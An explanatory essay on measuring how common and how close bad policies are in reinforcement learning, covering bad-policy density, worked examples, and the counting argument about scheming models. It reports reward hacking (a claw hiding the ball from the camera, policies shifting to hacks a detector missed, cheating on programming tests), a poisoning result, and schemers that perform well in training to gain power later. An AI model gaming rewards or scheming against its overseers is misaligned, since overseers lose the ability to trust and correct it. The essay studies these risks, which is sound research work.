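# Measuring how common and how close bad policies are, and whether this predicts training failures

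## What it means for bad behavior to be common or close

Training an AI system selects one way of behaving from an enormous number of possible ones, some of which its developers would accept and others they would reject. Researchers have proposed several measures of how common the unacceptable behaviors are and how close they are to acceptable ones, such as the fraction of possible behaviors that is unacceptable, or the size of the smallest change that makes an acceptable system unacceptable. A developer who could take such a measurement before a training run might learn how likely the run is to go wrong. The measures come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and they are easiest to explain in its terms.

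### Policies, rewards and training

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces that vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's current temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for which action to take in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". The transitions describe how fast the room warms and cools, which depends on physics the thermostat can't control. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transitions, a starting state and rewards, and is the standard formal model of a task in which one decision affects the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

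A policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that starts in a comfortable room and keeps it comfortable forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it needs three steps to warm the room first, its value is 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3.

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one may choose at random. We can count deterministic policies. For example, a thermostat that reads whole degrees from 50 to 89 has 40 states and two actions, which gives 2⁴⁰ policies, about 1.1 trillion, including "on at odd temperatures only". Training tries only some of the possible policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a search that passes through a sequence of candidate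 policies and tends to move toward those with higher reward. The paper assumes nothing about the path the search takes, because nobody understands well enough how large neural networks get from one policy to the next.

A language model fits the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition as appending that token to the text. Lambert more often treats a whole reply as one action. The model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, determine the probability of each token, so each setting of the weights is a policy, and training searches among policies by adjusting the weights.

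### When the score is not the goal

The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The two rarely match. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which makes eight deterministic policies. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would much prefer two clean rooms to one. A search that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

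Reward hacking is the usual name for gaining a high score through such a gap. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a policy trained on human ratings of how well a simulated claw grasped a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, where it looked like a grasp. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained language models with a reward that favored both the intended behavior and an undesired one. Under a standard algorithm, the policies converged to a high rate of hacking. When the experimenters penalized the hacks that a detector caught, the policies converged to hacks that it missed.

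A slip occurs when training turns acceptable behavior into unacceptable behavior. Whether one has occurred depends on where someone draws the line between the two. In a small problem, the line can be a threshold on true value, and any policy at or below it is bad. Nobody can compute the true value for a language model, so researchers use a behavior test instead. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for example, uses multiple-choice questions that each have exactly one misaligned answer. In one question, a student says they will judge advice on a paper by how many relevant references it includes, and the misaligned answer recommends adding many references regardless of relevance. The model's score is how often it picks the misaligned answers, and someone still has to decide what rate is too high.

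### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"Bad behavior is common" and "bad behavior is close" can each mean more than one thing. At least four quantities are in play:

- bad-policy density, the fraction of all deterministic policies that are bad
- the bad-neighbor share, the fraction of small changes to one acceptable policy that make it bad
- the width of the acceptable region, meaning how far one can move from a trained model before its behavior becomes bad
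- the amount of training it takes to leave that region

The cleaning robot example shows how closeness can differ when density is the same. Suppose the owner calls a policy bad if it cleans at most one room. Four of the eight policies are bad, so the density is one half. Density is a property of the task, so it is the same whichever policy the robot follows. Now let a neighbor be any policy that differs in a single room. A robot that cleans all three rooms has a bad-neighbor share of 0, because dropping any one room still leaves two. A robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom has three neighbors, two of which are bad, so its share is two-thirds.

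Something similar happens with full-scale models. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) points out that the chance of guessing a capable language model's weights from scratch is astronomically small. Yet when Gan and Isola added small random changes to the weights of large pretrained models, a substantial fraction of the changes improved performance on a given task. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. Good solutions were therefore very rare among all possible weights but common near the pretrained ones. The experiments tested skills such as arithmetic and programming, so they don't show whether misbehavior is equally common near a well-behaved model.

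The bad-neighbor share can also be tiny while the shortest way out is very short. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, estimated that for one 7-billion-parameter model more than 90% of random directions in weight space left its safety score intact at a given step size. A search for the worst direction found a cliff, where even a small move destroyed the model's abilities. Width, then, is not a single number. It is the distance to the edge in some direction, and an average over directions hides the one that matters if training happens to go that way. (*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) gave the region in which a safety-trained model still passes a safety test the name "safety basin".)

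Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured this dependence on direction in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained constant shifts to a model's internal activations, each of which produced one behavior, such as answering in a particular language, and then rotated the shifts. At least 90% of the effect survived a rotation of up to 34 degrees in general, but only 13 degrees when they rotated one trait's shift toward another's. Random changes to the weights also produced a behavior more often when its region was wider. The correlation was 0.43, so width and share are related, but measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

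Width also may not match the amount of training needed to make a policy bad, because training does not change a policy at random. The robot that cleans all three rooms is two changes away from being bad. Training that rewards every clean room will never make those changes, but training that instead penalizes the battery power used in each room can make them in two updates. Chen and colleagues saw the same contrast in a language model. Fine-tuning (further training) on data similar to the original kept the model safe over roughly the same distance as random changes did, while ten steps on harmful data broke its safeguards but left its mathematics and coding scores intact.

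### Near in which space, and by what unit

All of these except the density depend on a notion of distance, and there are at least four spaces in which to measure one.

In the space of actions, the natural way to measure the distance between two policies is to count the states in which they act differently. This count treats all states alike, even those that never occur. For example, a thermostat that acts wrongly only at 89°F is at distance one from a correct thermostat, but the two have exactly the same value if the room never gets that hot. For language models, the count also depends on whether an action is a token or a whole reply.

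The width of a region in weight space is meaningless unless we know how the weights were scaled. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this for networks built from rectifiers, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we multiply all the weights of one layer in such a network by 10 and divide those of the next layer by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. But a random change of fixed size is now ten times smaller relative to the first layer's weights and ten times larger relative to the second's. Rescaling in this way can make the region around a solution look arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's behavior. Even when the scaling is known, a narrow region need not be a warning sign. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that some functions have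 sharp optima simply because they are complicated.

Measuring the distance between outputs avoids this problem, because two networks that behave identically are at distance zero. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same output. Developers already use it to limit how far training moves a model. In Lambert's account, training maximizes the reward minus a penalty proportional to the divergence from the starting model, and researchers speak of spending a "KL budget".

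Whether a distance predicts anything can depend on the space in which it is measured. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained networks on a new task and tested which measure of change best predicted how much of an old task they forgot. In a small image-classification problem, KL divergence from the original network, which compares outputs, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). Three measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58%. With language models, KL accounted for 71%, and a concurrent study, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), reports a correlation of only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). Forgetting a skill is also a different failure from acquiring a bad habit. Still, KL predicted forgetting so much better than the weight measures did in the controlled experiment that a small change in weights can't be assumed to mean a small change in anything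 else.

Finally, one can measure distance by how much bad training data it takes to produce bad behavior. This distance can depend heavily on the unit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The models were all equally close to the bad behavior in number of documents, but the largest was more than 20 times closer as measured by share of the training data.

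### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that training goes wrong more easily where bad policies are common or close, and at least one plausible mechanism supports it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with a yes-or-no reward and under some idealized conditions, such training converges to the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence. Suppose that a model solves a programming task honestly 9% of the time, passes the tests by cheating 1% of the time and otherwise fails, and that the proxy rewards honest and cheating passes alike. The closest policy that always earns the reward drops the failures and rescales the rest, which gives 90% honest solutions and 10% cheating. If the two starting rates were swapped, the result would be 90% cheating. In this idealized case,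 how often the trained model cheats depends on how common cheating was at the start relative to honest solutions. A small failure may also grow, if the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is right that repeated optimization can turn a local shortcut into a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards.

The mechanism supports closeness in outputs, but it lends much less support to bad-policy density, which has a different origin. Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021) introduced that quantity in *Bad-Policy Density* to measure how hard a task is to learn. The larger the share of bad policies, the more policies an algorithm has to rule out before it finds a good one. They expected most tasks of practical interest to have very few good policies, so that the density would be close to 1. One weakness they listed is that the density ignores how the reward guides learning,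 so two tasks with the same density can differ greatly in difficulty.

The density of bad policies doesn't account for how the reward guides learning. This is a serious weakness for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because the danger comes from that guidance. For example, the density counts a thermostat that switches its heater at random the same as one that warms its own sensor while the room stays cold. Both are bad policies, but ordinary training soon gets rid of the first and may well settle on the second. A high density could therefore mean only that most policies are incompetent, which slows learning without making it dangerous.

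Applying the measure to alignment is therefore an extension that needs its own evidence. Researchers would have to take measurements on several models or tasks before training, then count the failures afterward. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) similarly asks whether a model's scores on existing safety benchmarks predict how readily reinforcement learning makes it harmful.

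## Setting a threshold and counting bad policies in a small problem

Bad-policy density is the easiest of these quantities to define exactly. For a task with a finite number of states and actions, a fixed starting state s₀ and a threshold τ, Abel and colleagues define it as follows:

density(τ) = (number of deterministic policies π with V^π(s₀) ≤ τ) ÷ (number of all deterministic policies)

V^π(s₀) is the value of policy π when the task begins in state s₀. A problem with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies.

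The density always lies between 0 and 1, and any fraction in that range is possible. For example, a task with one state and eight actions, three of which give too little reward, has a density of 3/8. Raising the threshold can turn good policies into bad ones but never the reverse, so it never lowers the density. Abel and colleagues consider the fixed scale from 0 to 1 an advantage because it lets us compare tasks without rescaling. The comparison still needs thresholds that mean the same thing in both tasks, which are hard to find.

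### A chain with three states

Abel and colleagues illustrate the density with a row of states. In a three-state version, the agent starts at the left end and moves left or right at every step. Moving left gives a reward of 0.05, and in the first state it leaves the agent where it is. Moving right gives a reward of −0.2, except in the last state, where it gives 1 and the agent stays there. The discount factor γ is 0.95. Until the agent reaches the last state, moving left gives the higher immediate reward, but an agent that accepts −0.2 twice can then collect 1 per step forever.

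There are 2³ = 8 policies. If we write each as three letters, for the actions in states 1, 2 and 3, their values are:

| Policies | What the agent does | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| LLL, LLR, LRL, LRR | stays in state 1 | 1.00 |
| RLL, RLR | goes back and forth between states 1 and 2 | −1.56 |
| RRL | goes back and forth between states 2 and 3 | −1.69 |
| RRR | goes to state 3 and stays there | 17.66 |

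Staying in state 1 is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. Going back and forth between states 1 and 2 gives rewards of −0.2 and 0.05 in turn, so it is worth (−0.2 + 0.95 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.95²) = −1.56. RRR gets a reward of −0.2 twice and then 1 on every later step, so it is worth −0.2 − 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 20 = 17.66.

At a threshold of 0, three policies are bad, so the density is 3/8. A value equal to the threshold counts as bad, so at a threshold of 1 the four policies that stay in state 1 are bad too, and the density rises to 7/8. It stays at 7/8 until the threshold reaches 17.66.

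Abel and colleagues compared this chain with an easier one in which moving left gives a reward of 0.5 and moving right has no penalty. As they raised the threshold from the worst possible value to the best, the density rose sharply in the harder chain and much more gradually in the easier one. With three states, for example, seven of the eight policies in the harder chain are already bad when the threshold is 14% of the way from the worst value to the best. In the easier chain, that doesn't happen until 40% of the way, because staying in state 1 has a value of 10 out of a possible 18.05.

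### What the count leaves out

Abel and colleagues list five weaknesses of their measure. One is that it ignores how the reward guides learning. The chain illustrates most of the other four.

The choice of threshold may be arbitrary. We can't determine from the chain whether 0 or 1 is the right threshold, and the density more than doubles between them. Abel and colleagues suggest plotting the density at every threshold instead of picking one, and also adding up the density over the whole range. Dividing that sum by the width of the range gives an average density, which is 0.80 for the harder three-state chain and 0.67 for the easier one.

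The density also depends on where the agent starts, which may give the starting state too much weight in a long task. If the agent starts in state 3 instead of state 1, every policy that goes right in state 3 is worth 20, whatever it does in the other states, and the density at a threshold of 1 drops from 7/8 to 4/8.

The count leaves out stochastic policies, such as one that chooses its action by flipping a fair coin at every step. That policy's value from state 1 is about 2.0, because it sometimes reaches state 3 and collects the reward there. It is therefore good at a threshold of 1, although seven of the eight deterministic policies are bad. This omission matters for language models, which are normally stochastic.

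The definition doesn't work for tasks with infinitely many states or actions, because there are infinitely many policies to count. Abel and colleagues propose replacing the count with the probability of drawing a bad policy, which requires choosing how likely each policy is to be drawn.

### Common and close come apart

At a threshold of 1, RRR is the only good policy. Changing its action in one state gives LRR, RLR or RRL, and all three are bad, so its bad-neighbor share is 3/3. At a threshold of 0, LRR is also good, so the share falls to 2/3.

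If we add three states that the agent can never reach, there are 2⁶ = 64 policies, because a policy still has to specify an action in every state. Each of the original eight policies now has eight versions, which differ only in their actions in the unreachable states. At a threshold of 1, 56 of the 64 are bad, so the density is still 7/8. But each good policy now has six neighbors, and the three that differ from it only in an unreachable state are equally good. The bad-neighbor share therefore falls from 3/3 to 3/6, and with 97 unreachable states it would be 3/100.

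The agent's situation is the same in all of these tasks. The share fell only because we added states that don't matter, so a low share isn't reassuring unless we know how many of the states do matter. Counting only changes in states that the policy visits would fix this example and give 3/3 every time.

The two quantities aren't completely independent, though. Geneticists do the same calculation when they ask how often a mutation changes an organism's traits. *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* (2013) defines the robustness of a gene sequence as the fraction of its single mutants that produce the same result. If we read states for positions in the sequence and actions for letters, the robustness of a good policy is one minus its bad-neighbor share. An upper limit on robustness in *Probabilistic Genotype-Phenotype Maps Reveal Mutational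 Robustness of RNA Folding* (2023) then becomes a lower limit on the bad-neighbor share. For a task with two actions and n states, in which a fraction g of the policies is good:

average bad-neighbor share of the good policies ≥ log₂(1/g)/n

This is because the members of a set of m good policies have, on average, at most log₂ m good neighbors each. In the chain, g is 1/8 and log₂ 8 is 3, so the limit is 3/3 with three states and 3/6 with six, and the chain meets it exactly in both cases.

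A high density of bad policies guarantees that some are close to good ones, but the guarantee weakens as the number of states grows. If one policy in a million is good and there are 40 states, on average at least half of all single changes to a good policy make it bad. With 1,000 states, the guaranteed share is only 2%. The 2013 study found that in a model of short RNA molecules, robustness rose roughly with the logarithm of how common a shape was, so rare shapes also tended to be fragile. This may not carry over to policies.

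### How many guesses it takes

Density does have one exact meaning for learning, which is that it determines how long blind guessing takes. Suppose we draw policies at random, each equally likely, and put each one back after testing it. The chance that k draws are all bad is the density multiplied by itself k times. To keep the chance of failure at or below d, we need densityᵏ ≤ d, and taking logarithms gives:

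k ≥ ln d / ln(density)

The inequality flips because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. For a density of 7/8 and d = 0.05, the ratio is −2.996/−0.1335, or 22.4, so we need 23 draws. After 23 draws the chance of having found nothing good is 4.6%.

Abel and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for an algorithm that draws a policy, tests it, discards it if it is bad and draws again. But their printed formula has the wrong base for the logarithm. It uses one minus the density, which is the share of good policies, and replacing this with the density corrects the result. The error comes from the proof, which takes (1 − density)ᵏ as the chance of failure, when it is the chance that all k draws are good. In the chain, the printed formula gives only 2 draws, after which the chance of failure is still 77%. It also gives fewer draws as bad policies become more common, when more are needed.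 At a density of 0.99 it gives a single draw, while the correct number is 299.

Each sampled policy also has to be tested, and the rest of the bound accounts for the number of episodes this takes. One episode is enough in the chain, where nothing is random. In a noisy task the algorithm has to average over several episodes, and the number needed grows with the square of the ratio between the largest possible value and the tolerated error. If the largest value is 20, the tolerated error is 5 and the allowed chance of a misleading average is 5%, about 30 episodes per policy are enough. Abel and colleagues run each episode for 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 20 steps in the chain. That looks too short, because more than a third of the discounted weight comes after step 20. RRR would score about 10.5 instead of 17.66.

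Abel and colleagues point out that neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears in the bound. That is true, but the density can hide them. In a chain with N states, only the policy that goes right everywhere is worth more than 1, so at a threshold of 1 or a little above the density is 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. With 20 states, a 95% chance of finding that policy takes about 3.1 million draws. (The formula holds up to 31 states. In a longer chain, the reward at the far end is so heavily discounted that the trip is worth less than staying in state 1, and every policy is bad.)

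### Learners that don't guess

Few learning algorithms draw whole policies at random. An algorithm that remembers what each action did can solve the long chain quickly, because it only has to learn 2N facts: where each of two actions leads in each of N states. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, cite a bound for R-MAX, an algorithm that treats each action as excellent until it has tried it. In a task without randomness, R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and T is the length of an episode. For a 20-state chain with 100-step episodes, that is 4,000 steps, or 40 episodes, compared with about a million episodes on average when drawing policies at random.

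*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar gap in a task where a diver starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the diver reaches it only by going right every time, with a small penalty for each move. The share of policies that reach it is 2⁻ᴺ. A learner that explores by acting at random needs 2ᴺ episodes on average to learn what is in the chest. A learner that assumes the chest holds treasure until its data show otherwise needs at most N. For N = 50, that is about 1.1 quadrillion episodes compared with at most 50.

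The gap also appears when the learner is a neural network. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) tested several networks on chains of growing length, giving each 2,000 episodes. Only the network that kept several value estimates for each action, and followed one of them for a whole episode, performed well on long chains.

Crude exploration is sometimes enough. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) reports that a network that mostly took the action it rated best, and occasionally a random one, solved a chain in which the correct action was the same in every state. Networks generalize, so they can easily find a policy of always taking the same action, but the density gives that policy the same weight as any arbitrary pattern of lefts and rights.

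Laidlaw and colleagues worked out every state and transition of 155 benchmark tasks, mostly video games, and compared several theoretical measures of difficulty with the results of actual training. The existing bounds predicted success poorly. A simpler property predicted it much better, which is whether it is optimal to always choose the action with the highest expected reward, calculated as if the agent will act at random after that action. This property held in 104 of the tasks. PPO, a popular training algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those, but in only 15 of the other 51.

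The three-state chain passes this test. In state 1, going right and then choosing every later action by coin flip is worth 2.05, against 1.95 for going left first, and going right is also worth more in the other two states. Adding a fourth state makes the chain fail, because in state 1 going left is now worth 0.85 and going right 0.84. The density of bad policies only rises from 7/8 to 15/16. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include this density in their comparison, but in this example it changes little when the chain goes from passing to failing, a change that their results suggest is important.

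Other measures of difficulty cover more specific obstacles. In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Conserva and Rauber separate the difficulty of visiting all the states from the difficulty of working out the best policy once the data have been collected. The diameter, for example, measures only the first difficulty. It is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. In a chain of N states it is N − 1, so it grows much more slowly than the number of bad policies.

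None of this transfers easily to neural networks. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained networks on the same underlying tasks using either a compact description of the state or an image as input. The choice of input often mattered more than the task's difficulty as rated by the small-problem measures.

Measures based on random policies can rank tasks in the wrong order. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) ran 10,000 randomly initialized networks on simulated robot arms and calculated how strongly the reward depended on the network's weights. A strong dependence is supposed to indicate an easy task. When every bit of progress toward the target was rewarded, the measure was 4.20 for an arm with two joints and 4.15 for an arm of the same length with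 one, which implies that the two-jointed arm is slightly easier. But training took longer on the two-jointed arm. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random networks are rarely close to a good policy, and so provide little information about how hard one is to reach. Bad-policy density is also calculated from random policies, but they did not test it.

Another simple fraction, the share of moves that earn a reward, fails in a similar way as a measure of how easy a task is. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes a maze-like task with 101 possible moves, 3 of which earn a reward. Removing up to four of the unrewarded moves raised the rewarded share from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but a random explorer reached the exit less often because the removed moves had helped it get there.

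### Why exact counting is hard

For the chain we could list all the policies, but the list doubles with every state we add. We can count the policies that are optimal from every state without listing them, by multiplying together the number of optimal actions in each state. This works because whether an action is optimal doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere. The same method can't count the policies that clear a threshold, because whether a policy does so depends on all its choices together, and a loss in one state can be made up in another.

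Abel and colleagues prove that computing the density exactly is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof uses one of these problems, subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target.

The proof turns the list into a task. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6. Each number gets its own state, and the agent starts by landing in one of the three at random. There it can take the number as its reward or take nothing, and then the episode ends. A policy therefore amounts to a selection from the list. The policy that takes the 3 and the 5 but leaves the 6 has a value of (3 + 5)/3, since each state comes up a third of the time. (The starting and final states also have actions, but these make no difference and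 cancel out of the fraction.)

The density at a threshold of τ is thus the fraction of selections whose sum is at most 3τ. The eight possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. We can check whether any selection adds up to 8 by comparing the density at 8/3 with the density at a slightly lower threshold. These are 5/8 and 4/8, so some selection adds up to 8. For a target of 7, both densities are 4/8, so no selection adds up to 7. Anyone who could compute densities quickly could therefore solve any subset-sum problem with two such calculations.

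The same argument shows that the density can reveal whether even one policy has a particular value. But the argument is about the worst case. If the numbers in the list are small, a table of the sums reachable so far solves subset sum quickly, so this construction produces hard tasks only when the rewards have many digits. The proof also applies only to computing the density exactly. Drawing policies at random and counting the bad ones gives a good estimate as long as the density is not too close to 0 or 1.

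### A grid with a pit of lava

Abel and colleagues' second test shows how much the result depends on the threshold. It used a standard textbook grid, four cells wide and three high, with a wall in one cell. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The goal in the top right corner gives a reward of 1, a lava cell directly below it gives a reward of −1, and entering either ends the episode. With 11 open cells and four directions, there are 4¹¹, or 4,194,304, policies. They estimated the density from 500 randomly drawn policies, then replaced the lava with an ordinary empty cell and repeated the estimate. They also varied the chance that the agent slips and moves in a random direction.

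When the agent never slips, we can count policies exactly by tracing routes. A policy reaches the goal only if it points the right way in every cell along some route. The shortest routes pass through five cells, including the start, so one policy in 4⁵ = 1,024 follows each. With the lava in place, there are two routes to the goal, and about 0.2% of policies reach it. The lava is one step closer to the start. Two four-cell routes and a few longer ones lead into it, and about 0.8% of policies end up there. The other 99% walk into a wall forever or go around in circles, and score 0.

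If we set the threshold just below 0, only the policies that end in the lava are bad, and the density is 0.8%. Raising it to exactly 0 also counts the policies that go nowhere as bad, which raises the density to 99.8%. Abel and colleagues saw the same jump in their estimates. At low slip rates, the problem looked trivially easy for thresholds in the lower half of the range, and very hard once a policy had to reach the goal to count as good.

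Removing the lava opens up more routes to the goal, and the share of policies that reach it doubles to 0.4%. At a threshold of 0, the density of bad policies therefore falls slightly, to 99.6%, as expected with one less hazard. But as Abel and colleagues remark, the curves make the grid without lava look harder. Without lava, the worst possible score is 0, so every threshold between the worst and best scores counts all the policies that never reach the goal as bad. With lava, about half of the range lies below 0, and hardly any policy is bad at those thresholds. An average over all thresholds would be roughly one half with lava and almost 1 without it, so adding a deadly cell would appear to halve the difficulty. Abel and colleagues warn that any version of the measure without a threshold may have to correct for the range of possible values.

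In the grid without lava, more slipping made more policies good, because an agent that is often pushed in random directions eventually reaches the goal whatever its policy.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal for safety here. Of the 99.8% of policies that miss the goal in the grid with lava and no slipping, only the 0.8% that end in the lava do any damage.

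## Choosing how to weight the possible policies

The 99.8% in the lava grid comes from counting every policy once, which is equivalent to drawing a policy at random with each equally likely. Other probabilities would give other percentages, so the fraction of bad policies is defined only after we choose the probabilities.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from geometry, to illustrate the problem. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, it is 1/4. The puzzle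 has no single answer unless we specify how we choose the chord.

For policies, there are three obvious choices:

- give every policy the same probability, as bad-policy density does
- draw a network's weights at random, as developers do before training starts, and see which policy results
- train many networks and see how often each policy results

Developers care most about which policies training produces. But measuring this directly requires running the training many times and counting the failures, which an advance measurement is meant to avoid.

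### Ten tasks

Suppose an agent has ten tasks. On each one, it can fail, succeed honestly or cheat, and cheating scores as well as succeeding honestly. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies, of which 2¹⁰ = 1,024 score perfectly. Only one of these 1,024 never cheats. If any cheating makes a policy bad and every policy gets equal weight, 99.9% of the perfect scorers (1,023 of 1,024) are bad.

Now suppose that training always produces a perfect scorer that has an independent 1% chance of cheating on each task. The chance that it never cheats on any of the ten tasks is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so only 9.6% of the outcomes are bad. The 1% could come from the starting model. Suppose that model solves each task honestly 99 times as often as it cheats, and training only removes the failures, as in the idealized case that Shenfeld and colleagues analyzed. Then 1% of the successes will be cheating.

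Drawing a network's weights at random gives yet another weighting of the policies. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) cites work by Teney and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights compute very simple functions. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all random networks behave the same way on all ten tasks and are equally likely to fail, be honest or cheat, while the other half are equally likely to follow any of the 59,049 policies. Then almost all the networks with perfect scores are either always honest or always cheating, in equal numbers.

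| How we draw the policies | Share of perfect scorers that cheat at least once |
|---|---|
| Each policy equally likely | 99.9% |
| Half treat all tasks alike | 51% |
| 1% chance of cheating on each task | 9.6% |

The tasks, the scores and the threshold are the same in all three rows. A preference for simple policies helps honesty here only because it removes the many mixed policies. It doesn't favor honesty over constant cheating, which is just as simple.

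The last row also depends on the chances being independent. With a separate 1% chance of cheating on each of 1,000 tasks, only 0.004% of outcomes are free of cheating. The chance on each task would also be 1% if 1% of trained models cheated on every task and the rest never cheated, but then 99% of models would be free of cheating, however many tasks there were.

### The counting argument for misaligned goals

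The best-known argument from this kind of count is about models' goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for the sake of a goal that reaches beyond the training episode. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, for example, the model has to want gold coins, something that almost always coincides with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, since almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to perform well in training. There are therefore more ways to be a high-scoring schemer than a high-scoring non-schemer, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

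Carlsmith is hesitant about the last step because it assumes that training is about equally likely to pick any individual model, when training may favor one class of models. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may still choose it. Training can also overcome a huge majority. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step can halve the set of goals that remain. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million.

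Carlsmith finds a weaker version of the argument persuasive and calls it "hazy". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good explanation of why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 training sums right has about 430 million digits, and the share of those that also get at least half of the other sums right was too small for standard software to compute. Weighting these functions equally predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but networks trained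 on this problem generalize.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope point to experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. They were also usually close in weight space to the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training passed near many such networks and still reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, where guessing would give 50%. So even when there are more bad functions than good ones, and bad networks are close by, training may never reach one. Belrose and Pope conclude that there is no basis for treating the possibilities as equally likely, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

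The best reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted settings of the weights rather than functions, because training adjusts the weights and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose the weights hold B bits of information and a function fixes only b of them. The other B − b bits can take any values, so 2^(B−b) settings compute that function. Each additional bit a function fixes halves its share of the settings. A short rule for addition can therefore have a far larger share than any single arbitrary table of answers. In a comment on their essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are for this reason "two sides of the same coin", and that neither predicts that networks will fail to generalize.

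This answers the addition example, but it doesn't settle whether scheming is likely. Byrnes argues that it takes fewer bits to leave a goal unspecified than to specify helpfulness, so most settings would still give the wrong goal. Carlsmith estimates how many bits a simpler goal might save. If a model already represents 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, this would use one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler goal would save almost nothing. Scheming also takes extra computation, because the model has to work out that it should go along with training. Carlsmith guesses that this might use 0.1% of the model's computation, and that it outweighs the saving.

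In a count, the same 50 bits amount to a factor of about a quadrillion. By the halving rule, 50 training steps could cancel that factor, but only if those steps reward the right goal more than the wrong ones. If a schemer and an honest model score exactly the same, the reward can't separate them, however long training lasts. The outcome then depends on the starting point and whatever else training favors, such as simplicity or speed.

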